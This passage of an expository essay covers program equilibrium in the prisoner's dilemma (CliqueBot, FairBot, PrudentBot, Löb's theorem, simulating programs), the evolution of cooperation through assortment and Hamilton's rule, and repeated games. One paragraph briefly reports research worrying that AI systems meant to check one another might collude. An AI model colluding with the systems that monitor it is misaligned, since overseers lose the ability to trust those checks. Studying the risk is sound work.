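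The other reply to the critic is that the players' beliefs are what matter. Capraro and Halpern stress that their results don't depend on what the other player would actually do. Fourny, following Dupuy, likewise says that players need only believe that others predict them correctly. If being rational means choosing well given one's beliefs, this reply protects Rose from the charge of irrationality. But the critic can answer that if her belief is true, we should analyse the larger game, and if it is false, the table was complete and she has given up a payoff of 1 for nothing. Capraro and Halpern more or less accept this about experiments, where they call such beliefs "arguably inappropriate". In that case, their model explains why people cooperate with anonymous strangers, but it doesn't show that they have a good reason to do so.

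Fourny's theory is less vulnerable to the objection, because Bill needs no signal from Rose. He works out what she will do by reasoning in another room. But a causal decision theorist will ask why his prediction would have been different if she had defected. Fourny, like Bicchieri and Green, points to entangled particles as a case of counterfactual dependence without causal influence. The theory assumes such a dependence between Rose and Bill without explaining it. Since they are not entangled, it has to come from something else, such as reasoning in the same way.

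## Programs that read each other's code

Fourny's players predict each other perfectly, but his theory doesn't explain how. One way to predict a computer program is to read its code. Suppose Rose and Bill each write a program that decides for them whether to hand over their cap, and each program receives the other's code before choosing. Bill's program can then work out what Rose's program will do and respond to it.

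In a *program game*, each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and outputs a choice in a base game, which can be any game. If Rose submits *p* and Bill submits *q*, her program plays *p*(*q*), his plays *q*(*p*), and the players receive the base game's payoffs for those choices. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program. Programs that never stop running would leave the payoffs undefined, so the rules either exclude them or treat a failure to stop as some default choice, such as defection.

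Preston McAfee described the idea in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. Howard's paper also set out the symmetry argument. The name comes from a 2004 article by Moshe Tennenholtz. In the 1980s, Binmore also suggested that players could be machines that exchange descriptions of themselves before playing, but he still thought cooperation irrational.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

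McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all found the same program for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If Rose and Bill both submit it, they get 2 each. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program defects and she gets at most 1, so neither owner can gain by switching.

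To make the comparison, the program needs access to its own code. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another, and so on. It can instead reconstruct its own text, as programs called *quines* do. A quine stores part of its text as data and uses the data twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to reproduce.

CliqueBot only compares two pieces of text, so it doesn't rely on the symmetry argument's claim that rational players choose alike, but it is fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't change how it runs, makes the two defect against each other. An extra space has the same effect, as does rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Rose could add a list of other acceptable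 programs, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

Looser comparisons of text can be exploited. In Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls a tournament held around 2014 in which some programs decided whether to cooperate by checking whether the other program contained a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

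### What program equilibria can achieve

Tennenholtz proved that programs can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. His result is called a *folk theorem*, after similar results about repeated games. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a combination of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if independent, possibly randomized, choices can produce it and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. With two players who may randomize, this lowest payoff equals the maximin payoff, which is 1 in the running game.

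Suppose Rose's program cooperates with probability *x* and Bill's with probability *y*. Since cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, Rose expects 1 − *x* + 2*y* and Bill expects 1 − *y* + 2*x*. Both get at least 1 as long as neither program cooperates more than twice as often as the other. These are some of the possibilities:

| Rose's program cooperates | Bill's program cooperates | Rose expects | Bill expects |
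|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 2 | 2 |
| always | two times in three | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| always | half the time | 1 | 2.5 |
| never | never | 1 | 1 |

To support any of these outcomes, each owner submits a program that checks whether the other program exactly matches a specified program. If it does, the submitted program cooperates with the specified probability. Otherwise it defects, so an owner who submits something else gets a payoff of at most 1. The proof relies on the same text comparison as CliqueBot, and the equilibria it constructs are just as fragile.

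### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. Their *FairBot* searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and defects otherwise. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs because any piece of code can be encoded as a number. As long as these axioms prove only truths, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

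It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, as they did for two players who imitate each other. But the search for a proof settles the matter. Let *R* be the statement that Rose's FairBot cooperates with Bill's, and *B* the statement that Bill's cooperates with Rose's. Peano arithmetic can prove each of the following steps:

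1. If *B* has a proof, then *R* is true, because Rose's program cooperates when such a proof exists.
2. If *R* has a proof, then *B* is true, for the same reason.
3. So if *R* and *B* both have proofs, both are true.
4. A proof of "*R* and *B*" yields a proof of each. So if "*R* and *B*" has a proof, then "*R* and *B*" is true.

The last step uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If arithmetic proves "if *X* has a proof, then *X* is true", then it also proves *X*. Step 4 has this form, so arithmetic proves "*R* and *B*". Both programs therefore find the proofs they are searching for and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

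We can't use Löb's theorem to prove whatever we like, because arithmetic can't prove in general that the statements it proves are true. It can prove "if *X* has a proof, then *X* is true" only for statements *X* that it can prove anyway. To see why, let *K* be "*R* and *B*", and let *L* be the sentence "If *L* has a proof, then *K* is true." *L* refers to itself, which Kurt Gödel showed was possible. Suppose that *L* has a proof. Arithmetic can verify that proof, so it can prove that *L* has one. Together with *L* itself, this yields a proof of *K*, so by step 4 *K* is true. We have shown that if *L* has a proof, then *K* is true, which is exactly what *L* states. This proves *L*, so *L* has a proof, and *K* follows.

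FairBots cooperate with each other because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. If each program instead cooperated unless it found a proof that the other would defect, both would defect, by the same argument.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. The two versions can also use different sets of axioms, as long as they share enough axioms for the argument to work.

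### Repairing FairBot's generosity

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect and fix it with *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot exploits it, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies.

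The second proof needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds this assumption when it looks for the second proof.

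PrudentBot also has to check how the other program treats a third party. If FairBot and an unconditional cooperator both provably cooperate with a program, proofs about how they treat that program cannot distinguish them. Barasz and colleagues show that a program that considers only proofs about how its opponent treats it cannot provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against an unconditional cooperator.

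They answer those who find this exploitation distasteful with a joking example about the common cold. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could in principle mutate into something worse for its host, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, the virus is an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody thinks the patient is obliged to go out and spread it. The example supports exploiting things that have no interests we care about, but it is less persuasive if the unconditional cooperator is acting for a person.

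### Proofs of limited length

FairBot, as described so far, can't be run as a program. No procedure can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist may never end. Critch studied a version called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which checks only proofs up to some length *k* and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate.

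Two such programs cooperate when *k* is large enough, because each can then find a proof that the other cooperates. A proof that traced the other program's search through every proof up to length *k* would take far more than *k* characters. But the argument from Löb's theorem only has to mention the number *k*, and writing a number down takes far fewer characters than counting up to it. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of the length of proofs, which shows that a short enough proof exists for large *k*.

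Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote out this framework in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They also used what they call a transposition argument to resolve the open question of what DupocBot does against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. One way to see the answer is to swap the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, which turns each program into the other. A short proof that CupodBot cooperates would therefore give an equally short proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements would have to be true, but DupocBot cooperates if it finds the first proof. So there can be no such proof, and DupocBot defects. By the same reasoning, CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot defects and cooperates, so its owner gets 0.

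A practical weakness of proof-based programs, as Cooper and colleagues point out, is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even with its complete code.

### Simulating the other program

Bill's program could instead run Rose's program and copy what it does. But if her program also runs his, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever chooses.

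Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses randomness to end the loop. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program, with his program's code as the input, and copies the resulting move. He compares this with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

When two such programs play each other, each simulated run has probability ε of ending the chain. The chain takes more than *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, and it takes 1/ε runs on average. If ε is 0.1, each program's choice takes 10 runs on average, and it takes more than 50 in only about one game in 200. The last run in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both programs cooperate every time.

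Suppose Rose switches to an unconditional defector. Bill's program now cooperates only when it does so outright, so she gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. She expects

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

which is no more than the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most ½.

She could also submit a program that cooperates with some probability *z*. Bill's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*z*, and she expects

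1 − *z* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*z*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*z*.

When ε is below ½, this is highest if *z* is 1, so partial defection doesn't help her either. Her cooperation raises the probability that Bill cooperates by 1 − ε, which again has to be at least ½ to make cooperating worthwhile. Rose also can't write a program that cooperates only when Bill's program is simulating it. Her program receives the same input, the code of Bill's program, whether it is simulated or actually run, so it can't detect the simulation.

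This construction is compatible with the proof-based ones. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) pairs it with an unbounded DupocBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates. The simulating program cooperates whenever DupocBot does, either outright or by copying it. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate.

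The simulating program occasionally cooperates even with an unconditional defector, so PrudentBot won't cooperate with it if PrudentBot requires certain defection against the defector. A small change fixes this: PrudentBot can lower the probability of defection it requires to at most 1 − ε. With this change, any two of these programs form a cooperative equilibrium, and so does any of them paired with a fourth program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply the other's. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of them.

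### More than two players

Oesterheld's program may not halt when there are three players. If each program simulates each of the other two with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. When ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, so the number of simulations tends to grow instead of dying out.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number of imaginary earlier rounds. If the number is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs in each earlier round, giving them random numbers that make them draw fewer rounds. The number falls with each level of simulation, so the process ends. The programs must also store results they have already computed, or the expected running time may be infinite.

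If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, this method supports every feasible outcome in which each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Without shared random numbers, it doesn't support all of them. In the paper's counterexample, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this by both hiring a lawyer, who enforces a split of 9 each.

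Suppose the first pirate's program defects three times in four. The other two programs can each detect this by simulation, but because they use separate random numbers, they respond at different times. They often fail to hire the lawyer together, and when only one of them hires him, the defector keeps his 14. The defector expects 10.75 if both respond to detected defection by hiring the lawyer, and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting. Both are more than the 10 he would get from an equal split, so the programs can't sustain that split.

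This difficulty doesn't affect the running game, where each player's choice changes each payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the other does. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs with separate random numbers can support every feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum.

### Seeing only how similar the programs are

Few real players can see one another's complete code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) ask what happens if each program learns only a single number measuring how different the two programs are. A mediator might supply this number, or the programs might be able to recognize their similarity from a common origin.

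In the simplest example, each owner chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. Each program observes the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn separately for each program and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, there is no gap and both programs always cooperate.

Suppose Rose lowers her threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so her program cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80 per cent of the time, and Bill's only if it is at most 0.9, which happens 90 per cent of the time. Cooperating less raises her expected payoff by 0.2, but Bill's lower rate of cooperation reduces it by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. In the running game she therefore breaks even, and the shared threshold is an equilibrium, though only just. If the payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation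 and 4 for exploitation, she would do worse by switching.

Any threshold between 0 and 1 that both programs share is also an equilibrium, in which they cooperate only some of the time. So is any pair of thresholds low enough to rule out cooperation. If we can choose how to measure difference, another folk theorem applies, and programs that see only one number can support every outcome that gives each player at least the minimum.

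Some of these outcomes depend on measures that don't fit the ordinary meaning of similarity, such as one that rates a program as closer to a particular rival than to its own copy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues exclude such measures by requiring that a program be most similar to its copies, that the measure treat the players alike, and that a program can always make itself look very different without restricting its own choices. In symmetric games like this one, an equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. If Rose were getting less than Bill, she could do better by submitting a copy of his program.

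The researchers also tried to train neural networks to cooperate in this way. The networks played a more complicated prisoner's dilemma with degrees of cooperation, in which full mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns adjusting their behaviour to do better against each other. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended in defection or close to it. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. Twenty-six of these ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. So learning can preserve some cooperation between similar programs, but in these experiments the networks needed that initial training and still lost part of the cooperation they began with.

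Language models can also play program games. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts, which people write and the models interpret. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which is about artificial agents, uses Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues worry more about cooperation than about its absence, because AI systems meant to check one another might collude. They study programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the other program might be. In their experiments, more informative distributions led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and after successful programs had spread at the expense of others. They conclude that how much such systems can learn about one another may matter.

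### Why causal decision theorists can accept this

When Rose plays against her twin, a causal decision theorist objects that her choice has no effect on his. In the program game, she chooses which program to submit, and that choice does affect what Bill's program does. If Bill has submitted FairBot and she submits FairBot too, his program finds a proof that hers will cooperate, so it cooperates. If she submits an unconditional defector, his program finds no such proof and defects. She gets 2 by submitting FairBot and 1 by submitting the defector. Causal and conditional expected utility agree on these numbers because Bill's program reads the code she submits and responds to it.

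Rose and Bill needn't be alike or share any history. Each owner chooses a program independently, as the definition of a Nash equilibrium requires, and only the programs' choices depend on each other. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues take the owners' point of view because this independence lets them avoid the disputes about Newcomb's problem.

Like Danielson's programs, FairBot can't reconsider, so Gauthier's difficulty about carrying out a cooperative intention doesn't arise. But if Rose's program reasons like a causal decision theorist and treats the other program's output as fixed, it will defect, and Bill's FairBot will defect against it. Rose therefore does better to submit a program that doesn't reason as she would in the ordinary game. A functional decision theorist would see this as a reason for Rose herself to reason differently, while a causal decision theorist can regard it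 as an ordinary case of choosing the right tool.

All this depends on Bill's program reading the code that Rose's program actually runs. If she could show FairBot but run a defector, or replace her program after his had chosen, she would get 3. Binmore's objection to Gauthier, that cooperation is rational only in a larger game with reliable commitments, therefore applies here too. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet", mainly because the perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial. Governments and companies may resemble the programs more than individuals do, but Barasz and colleagues don't think the results apply straightforwardly to any of them.

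### Which program to submit

Even with reliable code, the owners may not reach cooperation. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since no program Rose submits can earn her more than 1 against a program that always defects. Many unequal outcomes are also equilibria, so the owners may disagree about which to aim for. Suppose Rose's program cooperates two times in three, but only with a program that always cooperates, and Bill's follows the same rule. Neither program always cooperates, so both defect and each owner gets 1.

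No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues describe a less arbitrary example called TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. FairBot and PrudentBot both do badly against it. The researchers suggest that opponents like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but have no formal way of excluding them.

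Robustness is also hard to define. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist found it strange that the literature has no formal concept of robustness, although most of the recent work aims for it. An extra space in the code shouldn't prevent cooperation, but it is less clear how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time. FairBot always defects against such an opponent because it can't prove that the opponent will cooperate. Oesterheld's simulating program, with an ε of 0.1, cooperates with it 95.5 per cent of the time.

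## Correlation in populations: like meeting like

Programs that read each other's code cooperate because each responds to the other, but cooperation can also spread in a population where nobody reasons or responds to anything. Suppose 100 born cooperators and 100 born defectors pair up to play the running game once. Individuals tend to meet others of their own type, and they form 45 pairs of cooperators, 45 of defectors and 10 mixed pairs.

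In every mixed pair, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. But the cooperators average 1.8 and the defectors 1.2, because 90 of the cooperators met a cooperator and only 10 of the defectors did. If payoffs are numbers of offspring, and offspring inherit their parent's type, cooperators will make up 60 per cent of the next generation.

### The index of assortment

The *index of assortment*, *r*, measures how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to meet a cooperator:

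*r* = p(partner cooperates | cooperator) − p(partner cooperates | defector).

In the example, *r* is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In general, *r* is 0 if pairs form at random, 1 if individuals meet only their own type, and negative if opposites tend to meet.

If a share *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. The average payoffs are therefore

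cooperators: 2*r* + 2(1 − *r*)*x*

defectors: 1 + 2(1 − *r*)*x*.

Cooperators do better by 2*r* − 1, so they spread when *r* exceeds ½, which is also the threshold at which an evidential decision theorist cooperates with her twin. The difference doesn't depend on the share *x*, so even a few cooperators will eventually take over if *r* stays above ½, and cooperators will die out if it stays below.

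### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published a more general condition in 1964. If cooperating costs an individual *c* offspring and gives its partner *b*, then cooperation spreads when

*rb* > *c*.

This is *Hamilton's rule*. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, derive it for a large population that interacts in pairs. In each generation the share of cooperators changes by

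(*rb* − *c*) × *x*(1 − *x*) / *w*,

where *w* is the average number of offspring. In the opening example this is (0.8 × 2 − 1) × 0.25 / 1.5 = 0.1, which is the rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

Biologists originally defined *r* by ancestry, as the probability that two individuals share a gene inherited from the same ancestor. It is ½ for full siblings and ¼ for a grandparent and grandchild. Full siblings playing the running game are therefore at the threshold, where cooperation neither spreads nor declines, but it would spread if the benefit were 3. The statistical definition also covers unrelated individuals who are alike for some other reason.

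The simple form of the rule requires *b* and *c* to be the same whatever the partner does, so R + P must equal T + S. The running game meets this condition, since 2 + 1 = 3 + 0. If exploiting a cooperator brought 5 instead of 3, cooperating would lose 1 against a defector but 3 against a cooperator. Cooperators would then take over only if *r* were at least ¾, and would die out if it were ½ or less. Between those values, the population would settle on a mixture of cooperators and defectors, with a quarter cooperating when *r* is 0.6.

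The opposite can happen if cooperators do especially well together. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2.5 and the other payoffs are those of the running game. If *r* is 0.3, cooperators spread only if they already make up more than about 71 per cent of the population.

*Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha 2015) distinguishes this special version of Hamilton's rule from an approximate version, which assumes weak selection, and a general version, which is always true. In the general version, the cost *c* becomes the average difference in offspring between defectors and cooperators, after controlling for their partners' types, and the benefit *b* becomes the average difference that a partner's type makes.

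These averages change with the share of cooperators in the population. In the game where exploitation brings 5, with an *r* of 0.6, the cost is 1.8 and the benefit 3.2 when a tenth of the population cooperates. Cooperation spreads because 0.6 × 3.2 = 1.92, which is more than the cost. When a quarter cooperate, the cost is 1.875 and the benefit 3.125, so *r* times the benefit equals the cost.

Such a "cost" may not be what an individual loses by cooperating. In *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (2016), Okasha and Martens show that the statistical cost differs from the one a hypothetical experiment would find. In the example with a quarter cooperating, if an experimenter made randomly chosen individuals cooperate or defect without changing their partners, the average cost of cooperating would be 1.5, not 1.875. The general rule can therefore correctly predict whether cooperation will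 spread, even when its "cost" is not the effect of an individual's act.

### How a dominated strategy can win

Natural selection can favour cooperation even though a cooperator always does worse than a defector would with the same partner. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explained this in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994, online 2022) by comparing evolution with Jeffrey's theory of conditional expected utility.

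If individuals meet at random, a strategy's average payoff depends on how common each type of partner is in the whole population, but if meetings are correlated, it depends on how common each type is among the partners of those who use that strategy. These conditional proportions weight the payoffs as p(C₂ | C₁) and p(C₂ | D₁) do in Rose's conditional expected utility. A population can therefore settle on a strictly dominated strategy, as if its members were maximizing conditional expected utility. If correlation is perfect, each strategy meets only itself, and the one that does best against itself takes over the population.

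Jeffrey's test of ratifiability doesn't apply here, because the individuals in this population make no decisions that could screen off one individual's act from the other's. The correlation is between the acts themselves, as in van Fraassen's objection to Jeffrey.

### Where assortment comes from

The economist Ted Bergstrom studied populations of players who are hardwired to cooperate or defect. In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003), he calculated the index of assortment for relatives who inherit their strategies through genes or culture.

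A simple case shows how kinship produces assortment. Suppose parents pair up at random and each child copies the strategy of one parent, also chosen at random. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent and so have the same strategy. Otherwise they copy different parents, and their strategies are independent. The index is therefore ½.

Cultural inheritance can weaken the correlation between siblings. If a child copies a parent only with probability *v*, and otherwise copies a random member of the population, both siblings copy a parent with probability *v*², so the index of assortment between them falls to *v*²/2. When *v* is 0.9, the index is about 0.41, and cooperation dies out in the running game. Cooperation can recover if people tend to have children with partners of their own type. If the index of assortment between parents is *m*, the index between siblings is *v*²(1 + *m*)/2,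 which exceeds ½ when *v* is 0.9 and *m* is at least 0.24.

Assortment can also come from partner choice. An earlier version of Bergstrom's paper, *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2001), discusses people who choose partners using informative but imperfect signals of their type. Suppose 90 per cent of cooperators and 10 per cent of defectors look trustworthy. Everyone wants a trustworthy-looking partner, so those who look trustworthy pair with one another, and the rest pair among themselves.

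In this case *r* depends on how common cooperators are. It is 0.64 when they make up half the population, but 0.39 when they make up a tenth or nine-tenths. It falls when cooperators are rare because many of the people who look trustworthy are then defectors. It also falls when defectors are rare, because a defector turned away by people who look trustworthy can still find a partner among those who look untrustworthy, many of whom are then cooperators. In the running game, cooperators spread only if they already make up more than about 17 per cent of the population, and then level off at about 83 per cent. The threshold resembles Gauthier's world of Fooles, where the first constrained maximizers can't prosper, and the level they reach resembles Frank's stable mixture of honest and dishonest people.

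Geography can produce assortment without anyone recognizing anyone else. If offspring settle near where they were born, neighbours are often relatives and tend to share a strategy. People also disproportionately meet others from their own school, religion or culture. But neighbours may compete for food and space as well as cooperate, so an individual who helps a neighbour may leave less room for its own offspring. Okasha and Martens leave this competition out of their model by assuming that an act affects only the two partners.

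### Which preferences evolve

Evolution may also shape what individuals want and leave them to choose their acts accordingly. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences survive if people choose rationally, can't see each other's preferences, and reproduce according to their payoffs. Under their assumptions, an individual with stable preferences, whom they call *homo moralis*, maximizes

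(1 − *κ*) × (the payoff from an act, given what the partner does) + *κ* × (the payoff if both did that act).

An individual with a *κ* of 0 acts from ordinary self-interest, while one with a *κ* of 1 does what would be best if everyone did it, as in Roemer's Kantian equilibrium. Alger and Weibull find that the stable value of *κ* equals the index of assortment.

To see why, imagine a rare mutant in a population where everyone else behaves alike. With probability *r* it meets another mutant, which acts as it does, and otherwise it meets a member of the majority. Its average payoff is therefore the same weighted sum, with *r* in place of *κ*. If members of the majority already choose the act that maximizes this sum, the mutant can't do better.

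In the running game, defecting instead of cooperating gains *homo moralis* 1 on the first part of the sum and loses 1 on the second. Cooperating is therefore better by *κ* − (1 − *κ*) = 2*κ* − 1, so *homo moralis* cooperates when *κ* exceeds ½.

*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* disputes the general result with a counterexample and proposes a way to fix it. It also shows that the result fails if players can randomize or coordinate on asymmetric equilibria. When they can randomize, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as a form of ordinary altruism.

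In the game where exploitation brings 5, a population of lifelong cooperators and lifelong defectors with an *r* of 0.6 settles at a quarter cooperators. If each individual instead inherits a *rate* of cooperating and randomizes independently, the stable rate is about 44 per cent. Two relatives with the same rate still often act differently, so sharing a rate correlates their acts less than sharing a fixed act would. Altruists who gave their partner's payoff a weight of 0.6 would also cooperate about 44 per cent of the time in equilibrium.

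### Does evolution show what is rational?

Biologists often ask what an animal would do if it were trying to have as many descendants as possible. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the *heuristic of personification*. It assumes that a trait spreads if and only if a rational individual who wanted to maximize its fitness would choose it. Sober argued that the heuristic fails in the prisoner's dilemma. When *r* exceeds ½, cooperation spreads, but a rational individual would defect because defecting dominates. He conceded that this depends on the dominance argument, which some decision theories reject. An evidential decision theorist can keep the heuristic and conclude that the individual should cooperate.

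Okasha and Martens make natural selection and rational choice agree in a different way, by changing what the individual wants. They suppose that each player values its own payoff plus *r* times its partner's. As with any altruist in the running game, cooperating then dominates defecting when *r* exceeds ½, so even a causal decision theorist would cooperate, without any evidential reasoning.

This utility function isn't the only one that works. In the running game, the following three imaginary individuals would all cooperate exactly when natural selection favours cooperation:

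| What the individual maximizes | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff, treating its act as evidence about its partner's | 2*r* − 1 |
| Its own payoff plus *r* times its partner's | 2*r* − 1 |
| A weighted average, as *homo moralis* does, with *κ* equal to *r* | 2*r* − 1 |

The first is a selfish evidential decision theorist and the second an altruist who can reason causally. A biologist could not tell them apart by their behaviour. An individual that combined both ways of thinking would count the correlation twice. With an *r* of 0.35, it would value its partner's payoff at 0.35 of its own *and* expect its partner to be 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate if it cooperated itself. By the earlier formula for combining altruism with correlation, it would value the gain from cooperating at about 1.28, more than the 1 it gives up, so it would cooperate even though natural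 selection favours defection at this *r*.

The altruist's goal also stops matching evolution when costs and benefits depend on what the partner does. Okasha and Martens show that the weighted average, a formula they trace to the biologist Alan Grafen in 1979, still matches it in populations of lifelong cooperators and defectors. They require the imagined goal to stay fixed as the population evolves, because a goal that could change along with behaviour would explain nothing. This requirement rules out using the statistical costs and benefits of the general Hamilton's rule as a goal. It also creates a difficulty when *r* changes, as it does with partner choice, because both the altruist's goal and the weighted average contain *r*. Okasha and Martens leave open whether any such goal exists in more complicated populations.

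Hamilton's *inclusive fitness* separates what an individual causes from what it receives. It leaves out the help and harm the individual gets from others and adds the effects it has on them, each weighted by relatedness. The alternative, sometimes called *direct fitness*, counts all the offspring an individual has, including those it owes to its partners' help. Martens (2019), in *Hamilton meets causal decision theory*, accepts that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent but argues, by analogy with Stalnaker's version of causal decision theory, that only inclusive fitness separates the causes of altruism's evolution without ambiguity.

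The running game illustrates his distinction. In the direct count, cooperators have more offspring because their partners cooperate more often, even though a cooperator's act may not influence its partner. In the inclusive count, the act takes 1 offspring from the individual and gives its partner 2, and *r* determines how much those 2 contribute to the spread of cooperation. Birch (2016), in *Hamilton's two conceptions of social fitness*, adds that Hamilton's argument for the equivalence requires that costs and benefits add up in a simple way and that the individual control the behaviour.

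Suppose Rose belongs to a population in which cooperation has spread because *r* is 0.8. She is paired with Bill, who is about to hand over his cap. If she keeps hers, she gets 3 instead of 2, whatever the history of her population. A lineage that turned to defecting would do worse, because its members would mostly meet one another, but Rose has only one partner and one choice to make. A causal decision theorist can accept everything biologists report about the spread of cooperation and still tell her to keep her cap. An evidential decision theorist can reply that her choice is evidence about Bill's, but the average correlation in the population doesn't guarantee this once she takes into account what else she knows.

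Evolution can give Rose a reason to cooperate by making her care enough about Bill, and that reason doesn't depend on any correlation between their choices. If she cares about others because her ancestors mostly met relatives, she may still want to help a stranger whose choice is independent of hers.

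## Repeated dilemmas

If Rose and Bill expect to meet again, Rose has a more ordinary reason to cooperate. Bill will know what she did today when he chooses tomorrow, so her cooperation can cause him to cooperate. This reason applies even if the players aren't alike and can't read each other's intentions.

### When another round is likely enough

Suppose Rose and Bill play the running game each day with fresh caps, and each round is followed by another with probability δ. Bill cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*.

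If Rose uses the same strategy, both cooperate every day. The expected number of rounds, counting today's, is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), so she expects R/(1 − δ). If she defects today, she gets T now and P in every later round. She therefore does at least as well by cooperating when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running game, this threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = ½. Defecting gains her 1 in the current round and loses her 1 in each later round, so cooperating is worthwhile if she expects at least one more round. When δ is 0.8, she expects 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. When δ is 0.25, she expects 2.67 from cooperating and 3.33 from defecting. If exploiting a cooperator brought 5 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least ¾.

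She gains nothing by waiting for a better moment to defect, because she faces the same comparison in every round. Bill's threat is also credible, because once either player has defected, each expects the other to defect from then on, and the best reply is to defect.

John Nash worked out much of this in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described the grim strategy, noted that it is in equilibrium with itself when the number of rounds is indefinite, and saw that a fixed chance of stopping is equivalent to a fixed rate of interest on later payoffs.

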